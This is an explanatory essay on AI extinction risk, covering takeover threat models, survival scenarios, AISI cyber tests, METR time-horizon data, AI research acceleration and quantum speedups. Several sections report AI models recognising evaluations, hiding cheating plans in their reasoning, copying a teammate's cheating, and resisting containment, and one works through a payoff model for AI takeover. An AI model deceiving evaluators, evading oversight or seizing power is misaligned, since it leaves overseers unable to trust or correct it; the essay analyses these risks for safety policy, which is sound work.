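MIRI's argument for extinction risk begins with the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The Go program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from no skill to playing better than any person. The size of the birth canal made it hard for evolution to enlarge the human brain, but giving an AI ten times as much computing power may only require connecting more chips. MIRI also expects something like Good's intelligence explosion, and concludes that human-level systems would probably soon lead to ones that far surpass people in science, economics and war.

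An AI able to kill everyone would not necessarily have a reason to do so. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, records 12 pessimists giving the usual explanation of why it might. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue resources and its own preservation, and would displace humans because most of the goals it could have leave no place for them. Cappelen and colleagues give two sources of conflict: computing uses physical resources that people also want, and people will try to keep control of the system. People might also die without being targeted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most large changes to the world would be bad for them.

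These are better reasons to expect disempowerment than extinction. Once people could no longer threaten the system, the struggle for control would be over, and the system could spare them by giving up only the resources they used. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems take over the Earth and leave humanity something like a wildlife refuge. They doubt that competition for resources would stop there, since a system with a reason to push people down to subsistence would usually have a reason to push them lower. But even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them if the system had resources to spare. Competition would cause extinction only if the system had a use for almost all resources and almost no concern for people. MIRI thinks current training methods would produce such a system, but that doesn't follow from the system's power.

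### What survival would require

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They find four main "survival stories", and the argument fails at a different point in each.

| Survival story | What happens | Carlsmith's premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build | 1: such systems become possible |
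| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 2: incentives lead people to build them |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no wish to destroy humanity | 3 or 4: avoiding harmful power-seeking is hard, and some systems seek power |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | 5: power-seeking grows until humanity loses control |

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories holds, so a pessimist has to believe that all four will fail. That is easier to believe if the failures have a common cause. A race between companies, for instance, could prevent a ban and also leave too little time for alignment and oversight.

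A technical plateau would prevent the loss of human control only if a scientific barrier to more capable AI lasted for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues note that some critics expect large language models never to plan well, or to run out of human data, but these are mostly reasons to expect delay. Recent evidence also makes a plateau just above today's level look unlikely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

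### Slow adoption and resilience

AI capabilities might rise quickly and still change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They mainly dispute the assumption that a capable system soon becomes a powerful one. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

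Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators hardly affected measured productivity, because factories had to change their layout and reorganise work before they could benefit. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads.

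Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly run the economy. It is much weaker protection against a system that breaks into computers, because an intruder does not need its victim to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this about human attackers in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Against misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems.

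The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested current models against a hardened network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

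The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect public use. The institute had not deliberately left a way in, however. The models were doing the task they were given, so the result is evidence of their ability but not of their inclination to attack. Keeping control of a network that people can physically disconnect is also much harder than breaking into it.

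The pace of progress is the most worrying part for the resilience argument. In April 2026 AISI had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and within eight months a model broke into the hardened one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems with poor defences, and few of those can rebuild their security in eight months. Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities first, but somebody has to organise and pay for that work, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Resilience is still a sensible policy, but the argument for it is less convincing as a prediction that things will turn out well.

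Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. The Hugging Face hack counts against this, because Mills attributes it to an unreleased model. If a system can do harm from inside the company building it, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claims that AI will diffuse slowly and that controlling it is enough without aligning it.

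### Warning shots and bans

Perhaps AI will frighten people into halting its development in time. A ban would have to be worldwide and lasting, even though each company or country would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident, or "warning shot", could lead to the necessary agreement if it were large enough, if AI had clearly caused it, and if a small change to the system would not obviously have prevented it. Accidents large enough to change minds are less likely than small ones, which people can easily ignore.

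People have abandoned some technologies after they caused deaths, but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have not banned cars or polluting devices in general. None of the successful examples has held back a technology for close to a thousand years.

The incidents of 2026 have had some effect. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work. According to Mills's sources, people in both companies are debating whether to train new models at all. These responses are voluntary and fall far short of a worldwide ban. The incidents were also fairly small, and a company can treat each one as a fault to correct.

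A warning shot requires a system that tries to gain power and fails, but a system that understood how people would react would have a reason to wait until it could succeed. If humans lose control gradually, there may be no single alarming event, and a ban would become harder to impose each year as the economy grew more dependent on AI.

### Living alongside powerful systems

Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity could survive through alignment even if AI systems were indifferent to people rather than perfectly moral. A system might, for example, care only about abstract mathematics and be able to study it without getting in anyone's way. But a company whose AI did this would build another that was more useful, and useful systems work for some people in competition with others.

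A powerful system might still choose to cooperate, as rival states usually do. Cappelen and colleagues point out that peace between states rests partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. They also think systems would be more dangerous if people constantly replaced them, took what they produced and frustrated their goals, which is a reason to treat them better.

Suppose that an AI system can get 60 units of whatever it wants by trading with people, 100 by ruling them, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If human labour loses its value and trade brings in only 10 units, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. Cooperation is therefore safest while people have something to offer, and the progress that makes AI powerful may reduce what they can offer. A system that cared about people for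 their own sake would not need gains from trade as a reason to cooperate.

### Oversight, by people and by other AI systems

If powerful systems turn out to be misaligned, people could survive by catching them every time, but this would be very hard to sustain over long periods. With a 1 per cent chance of fatal failure each year, humanity would have even odds of lasting about 69 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 9,500. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any safety tool can be that reliable, because each depends on something fallible. They also expect success to undermine itself, because researchers will keep building stronger systems as long as existing ones seem safe.

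Mills's report, published on 24 November, suggests that oversight is already under strain. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources are anonymous, and losing control of a model in a test is not a permanent loss of control. Still, the argument that oversight will keep AI under control depends on control improving at least as fast as capability, and these sources see the gap widening.

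The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed that aligned AI systems could restrain misaligned ones, and Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. They give a simple model of why many systems may be safer than one. If any given system has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, a single dominant system would give people a 60 per cent chance of getting everything and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. In a large population of systems that bargain according to their strength, the aligned ones would secure about 60 per cent of the resources, and humanity would survive.

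The model fails if the systems fight instead of bargaining, if a misaligned minority can kill everyone anyway, or if making a system safe makes it much weaker than its rivals. It also assumes that systems turn out aligned or misaligned independently, which is doubtful when many are copies of a single AI model. AI systems may not police one another either, since the agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a teammate's cheating.

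### Whether better alignment lowers the total risk

A powerful system that does what its operators want is only as safe as they are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that progress on alignment could therefore raise the danger of misuse. By AGI they mean a system much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which is closer to superintelligence. If a misaligned system of this kind could dominate humanity, so could a person or group who controlled an aligned one. A would-be dictator could do little with a misaligned system, because it would not reliably carry out their plans.

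The trade-off can be written as a sum:

total risk = (1 − a) × T + a × M

Here a is the chance that the system is aligned, T is the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe by taking over, and M is the chance that people use an aligned system to cause a catastrophe. If T is 30 per cent and M is 10 per cent, raising a from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 20 to 12 per cent. If M is 40 per cent, the same improvement raises the total from 35 to 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that better alignment reduces the total only when people using an aligned system are less likely to cause a catastrophe than a misaligned system is.

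The risk of misuse depends heavily on whose goals the system serves. A system that gave weight to everyone's interests, and continued to do so, would refuse to help a dictator, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the view that alignment leads to misuse by definition. They think a trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse is likely in practice because current alignment techniques work for almost any goal. Developers can use human ratings to make a model helpful and harmless, but the same procedure can make it serve other goals, and a small amount of further training can undo the original training. In AISI's test, the models' cyber safeguards had been switched off, so those safeguards do not constrain anyone with that much control over a model.

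Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, lets developers repair a bad goal, but it also lets a thief or a government replace a good one. A system that resisted changes to its goals would be harder to misuse, but developers would also have more trouble fixing it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment, since it may lower the risk of takeover by more than it raises the risk of misuse. They favour adding measures that should reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. They expect laws and institutions to be more effective against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because these can limit who has access to a system and what those people may do with it, but could not stop a sufficiently powerful system that already aimed to disempower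 humanity.

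## Why fast capability growth makes alignment harder to verify

Human oversight, outside risk assessments and liability for harm all depend on someone being able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. This would be hard even if AI stopped improving, because a misaligned system may behave well during tests. Progress makes it harder still, because tests take time to build and the models change in the meantime.

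### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 tasks, chosen at random from those it will be given in use, and it misbehaves on none. The developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still misbehave up to 100,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

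Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet later. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests in which the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level. The situations that matter most for existential risk are also the hardest to include in tests, because no developer wants to test a model by giving it a real chance to seize a power grid.

Somebody also has to grade the model's work. An experienced programmer can read a short program and see what it does. But if a model produces a week's worth of research on a subject in which it is more capable than the grader, the grader may miss an error or a deliberate fault. Work is sometimes much easier to check than to do. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, for example, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a research plan is wise or a report is candid. If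 a grader consistently misses a kind of fault, training rewards it and testing then fails to catch it.

Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.5 per cent. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 18.5 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably do so again.

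Evaluators know about this problem and look for other evidence. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. But Baker and colleagues found that models can learn to write reasoning that hides a plan to cheat, and the checklist relies on the developer's honesty and knowledge of its own model.

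### What tests, inspection and proof can establish

In behavioural tests, a single clear case of sabotage is enough to show that a model will sabotage its work in at least one situation, but no number of clean runs can show that it never will.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, could in principle detect bad goals hidden behind good behaviour. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its internal activity may show signs of this. Researchers can rerun a model on ordinary chips as often as they like and record every number in it, which they could not do with the state of a quantum computer. But the numbers are hard to interpret. A probe can show that some information is present without showing that the model uses it, and researchers have to choose in advance what the probe looks for. They get stronger evidence by altering the internal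 activity and checking whether behaviour changes as they predicted. Even then, a model in which they find one bad goal may have others.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but it covers the narrowest range of properties. A proof can show that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input. For example, engineers might prove that the software confining a model never opens an unauthorised network connection. But nobody knows how to write "pursues goals that people endorse" as a specification, and a specification that omits something important has the same defect as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete objective. A proof also holds only if its assumptions about the hardware and the operators are true. Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should make such proofs easier to produce, but they don't supply the missing specification.

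For now, then, most evidence about a model's goals comes from behavioural tests, with interpretability as a partial check on them.

### A test that takes a year

A good safety test is slow to build. Its designers have to write realistic tasks and check that the graders agree with one another. They also have to show that the test catches faulty models, for instance by training some with known faults, as Højmark and colleagues did. Suppose all of this takes 12 months. If time horizons double every d months, then over T months they grow by a factor of

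2^(T/d)

In 2025, METR estimated a doubling every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, converts to about threefold growth a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By November 2026, METR's figure had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A better training method, AI systems doing AI research or quantum computers might halve the doubling time again.

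| Doubling time | Growth in time horizons over 12 months | Time to build a test if growth is to stay at 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 6.2 months |
| 1.8 months | 102-fold | 3.1 months |

Suppose the designers start work on a test when the best models can handle one-hour tasks. At the slowest of these rates, the best models can handle tasks of about three hours by the time the test is finished. At the fastest, they can handle tasks of 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. An agent that works for 100 hours has many more opportunities to acquire access it does not need, and a grader has far more to read.

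A test can remain useful as models improve. For example, it is as important to test whether a strong model stops when told to as it is for a weak one. But a test becomes less reliable where it depends on the model's limitations, such as being unable to tell a simulated office from a real one or to escape a confined environment.

Measuring capability itself also takes more labor as tasks get longer, because skilled people have to do the tasks first. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work. Tasks ten times as long would require 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of one person's working time. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), so it had to build longer ones as models improved.

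### What a time horizon leaves out

A tenfold rise in time horizon does not mean a tenfold rise in danger. METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, don't measure whether a model has harmful goals or the access to act on them. Succeeding half the time is also not enough for a long plan. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success and no second attempt, would work about once in a million tries. Real plans allow second attempts, but seizing power without alerting anyone would require much better than even odds at each stage.

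The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

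Individual estimates are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already complete nearly all the available tasks. The rate of growth looks more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation tested. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time would put the tenfold growth in the table between eightfold and 13-fold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could have biased the results.

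The sharpest criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from staff handing over impossible or badly described tasks, which would make any worker look unreliable. But the gap is large, and Naam found that it was growing. Time horizons are better for measuring how fast models are improving at well-defined work than for forecasting what they will soon do unaided.

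### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

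The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Given this uncertainty, METR said that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

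METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

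Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That split would have been some of the best available evidence on whether safety work was keeping up.

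Anthropic's acceleration can also be explained without AI systems doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started by a pseudonymous writer in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast that year, around the time when developers introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year later. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration, so the dispute is mainly about why it has continued. The material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence for its answer to that question.

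Either explanation may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's own accounts of the risk. Reviewing the February 2026 report, METR (2026) objected that a survey of staff on their use of AI was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whether they had was still in dispute in November, when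 better models already existed.

### Harder to measure, and not faster everywhere

The November study by Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that publicly available models were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks to its collection, and more open-ended ones that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of verification, so this result is especially relevant here, even though it comes from only one of dozens of tasks.

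Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, AI was making 91.3 per cent of DeepMind's code changes by September, but it needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction in only 11.9 per cent of the bundles of changes that engineers submitted. AI can evidently make most of a company's code changes while people still direct most of the work.

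A month later, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's latest gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The term covers any use of AI to help build better AI, so he may have meant something that had helped without yet changing the trend. The effect may also have become visible only after September. Until companies publish comparable figures, outsiders can say only that one leading developer has probably accelerated a good deal and another had not by the autumn.

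### Whether AI research could feed on itself

A doubled rate of progress is worrying mainly because the rate may keep rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this acceleration.

Whether that happens depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research faster, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Suppose that every doubling of capability makes research s times as fast, and that the next doubling requires h times as much work. Each doubling then takes h/s times as long as the one before. If h/s is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months in total.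 Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but perhaps not before superintelligence. If h/s is 1.25, the next two doublings take 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress slows.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar line of reasoning to interpret METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability in her model is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it, so their growth rates add up. If each had supplied half of past growth, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter equally:

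research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra computing power, research goes three times as fast only if labour becomes nine times as productive. Her range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because the easier discoveries have already been made. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the benefit at about 12 times. She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely agrees and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

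Under the same formula, compute could hold progress back. If doubling capability doubles the labour that AI supplies but leaves experiment compute unchanged, research becomes only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. An explosion then requires each doubling to be less than 1.4 times as hard as the last. A Huxiu article predicts that progress will follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower. Training a large model takes months, building new data centres takes years, and steady gains may need exponentially more experiments. The article also argues that AI has no reliable way to check its own work on open-ended problems, so a system left to improve itself might learn to exploit its own measures of success.

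These limits make an endless explosion implausible, but none of them has to take effect soon. They do not rule out two or three years of very fast progress, which would be enough to outpace many year-long safety tests. Knowing the value of h would settle much of the argument. METR saw some of the relevant evidence at Anthropic but could not publish it.

### If safety research speeds up too

So far the time needed to build a test has stayed at 12 months while everything else has accelerated. That is unfair to verification, since AI can also write test code, run experiments and read transcripts. Let a be the factor by which capability growth speeds up and v the factor by which verification does. The doubling time falls to d/a and the time to build a test to T/v, so while the designers are building it, models grow by a factor of

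2^((T/d) × (a/v))

This expression depends on a and v only through their ratio, a/v. If verification speeds up as much as capability does, models outgrow each new test by exactly as much as before. Fast progress makes alignment harder to verify only if verification speeds up less. Suppose we start with a 12-month test and a doubling time of 3.6 months, and capability growth then doubles in speed. If verification stays the same, models grow 102-fold during the work. If verification also doubles in speed, they grow tenfold, as before, and if it triples, they grow less than fivefold.

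There are reasons to think v will be smaller. AI can accelerate only some parts of a project, and the rest soon takes up most of the time. If AI makes half of a 12-month project ten times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the project still takes 6.6 months, a speed-up of only 1.8. The slow parts of verification include deciding what to look for, observing how people use a system and persuading a company or regulator to act on the results. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals. Capability research also needs good judgement, but researchers can at least use benchmark scores to measure their progress, whereas nobody has a reliable score for alignment.

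AI can help a great deal with verification where the rule is clear. Vaid's AI reviewer, for example, rejected nearly every cheat. If verification could be split into many small checks like this, v might well exceed a. It is harder to decide how far to trust the reviewer, since a misaligned one could approve its successor's faults, and checking the reviewer also takes time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave many problems to an aligned superintelligence, but not the ones that arise before it exists. Verifying that the superintelligence is aligned is one of those problems.

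Fast progress may also help safety research, because stronger models make better test subjects. Nobody could have studied reward-seeking in the CoinRun agent, which had no representation of a grader, and another decade of work on such agents might have taught researchers little about language models. This is a good reason to run safety research on the newest models and not to expect too much from work done far in advance. It is a weaker reason to build new models quickly, because once a model with a new ability exists, researchers learn more if they can study it for a year than if a very different model replaces it after three months.

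### Pauses and compute overhang

If verification cannot keep up, developers could slow down until it does. The best-known argument against pausing is that it might build up a compute overhang. Suppose that developers stop training larger models for two years while chip factories keep working, and that the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year. The first training run after the pause could then use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, researchers could have tested models of intermediate size first. A new training method that needs a tenth of the computing power can have a similar effect without a pause, because the existing chips could then do the work of ten times as many.

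The argument is sound, but it assumes that people keep buying chips they are not allowed to use. Much of the spending on chips depends on companies expecting to sell better models, so a long pause would probably slow chip production, and an agreement could restrict chips as well as training. The jump at the end of the pause would also happen only once, and two years would be long enough to build and validate two 12-month tests, one after the other, while the models did not change. Overhang is a reason to end a pause gradually, with limits on the size of each new training run.

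Short pauses create little overhang. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the US Congress bar developers from using a breakthrough model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days after training it. If the stock of chips doubles each year, it grows by about 19 per cent in three months. Such a freeze would also interrupt the feedback from each model to its successor that would produce an intelligence explosion. But 90 days is only a quarter of the time needed for the year-long test. Developers could use a freeze to run existing tests, but would have little chance of building one for an ability they had not expected.

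## How much quantum computers could speed up AI training

If quantum computers made AI capability grow faster, most directly by speeding up training, they would leave less time for safety tests. A quantum speedup is the reduction in steps or time that a quantum algorithm achieves over the best known classical algorithm, which runs on ordinary chips. The speedups known so far offer little for training large models. Some are too small to make up for the slowness of quantum hardware, and the larger ones require conditions that these models do not normally meet.

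### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, the qubit has a 36 per cent chance of giving 0 and a 64 per cent chance of giving 1. Measurement also ends the superposition of 0 and 1, so measuring again gives the same result.

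A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them. But a measurement returns only one string of 50 bits, so this is not the same as trying 10¹⁵ answers at once. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so different routes to the same result can cancel or reinforce each other, which is called interference. Quantum algorithms use interference to make wrong answers mostly cancel and a right answer likely, but people know how to do this for only some problems.

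Qubits are also fragile, and errors build up during a calculation. An ordinary computer can guard against errors by keeping several copies of a bit and taking a majority vote. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* explains that this fails for qubits because nobody can copy a qubit with unknown contents, and measuring it would end its superposition. Error correction instead spreads one qubit's information over a group of physical qubits. Extra qubits check only whether neighbouring qubits still have the right relation to each other, which indicates where an error probably occurred without revealing the contents.

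The whole group is called a logical qubit. If the error rate of the physical qubits is well below a threshold, larger groups make fewer errors. In 2024, Google built one logical qubit from 101 physical ones.

Error correction also makes quantum computers slow. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimate that a Toffoli gate, a basic logic operation, would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine made of superconducting circuits. An ordinary chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. A quantum algorithm is therefore faster only if it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary one.

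### Quadratic speedups

Suppose someone wants to find one item in an unordered list of N items. An ordinary computer has to look at half of them on average. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every item the same amplitude, 1/√N, and each step at first raises the right item's amplitude by about 2/√N. That amplitude gets close to 1 after roughly 0.8 × √N steps. For a million items, that is about 800 steps instead of 500,000. This speedup is called quadratic because the number of classical steps grows as the square of the number of quantum steps. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of earlier results that a quadratic speedup is the best possible for this problem.

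Quadratic speedups apply to a wide range of tasks, including search, optimisation and several kinds of machine learning. Unfortunately for the quantum computer, ordinary computers can usually divide such tasks among many processors. Suppose a quantum step takes time t_Q, a classical step takes t_C and there are P classical processors. Ignoring small constant factors, the two methods take equally long when

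√N × t_Q = N × t_C / P

which gives

N = (P × t_Q / t_C)²

The quantum method is faster only for problems larger than a certain size, called the crossover point. If a quantum step takes one millisecond, a classical step takes one microsecond and the classical computer has a million processors, the crossover point is N = 10¹⁸. A problem of that size takes the quantum computer a billion steps, or about 12 days.

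These figures are optimistic for the quantum computer. In a minimal example by Babbush and colleagues, each quantum step consists of only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, while a single classical processor needs 33 nanoseconds for the same step. The quantum computer would overtake one processor after 2.4 hours, but would need about a year to overtake 3,000. They also calculated that a quantum version of simulated annealing, a real optimisation method, would need 320 days to overtake even one processor on a problem with 512 variables.

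With a larger speedup, the crossover would come much sooner. If the number of classical steps grew as the fourth power of the number of quantum steps, the crossover in the example with a million processors would come after one second instead of 12 days. Babbush and colleagues therefore urge researchers to look beyond quadratic speedups.

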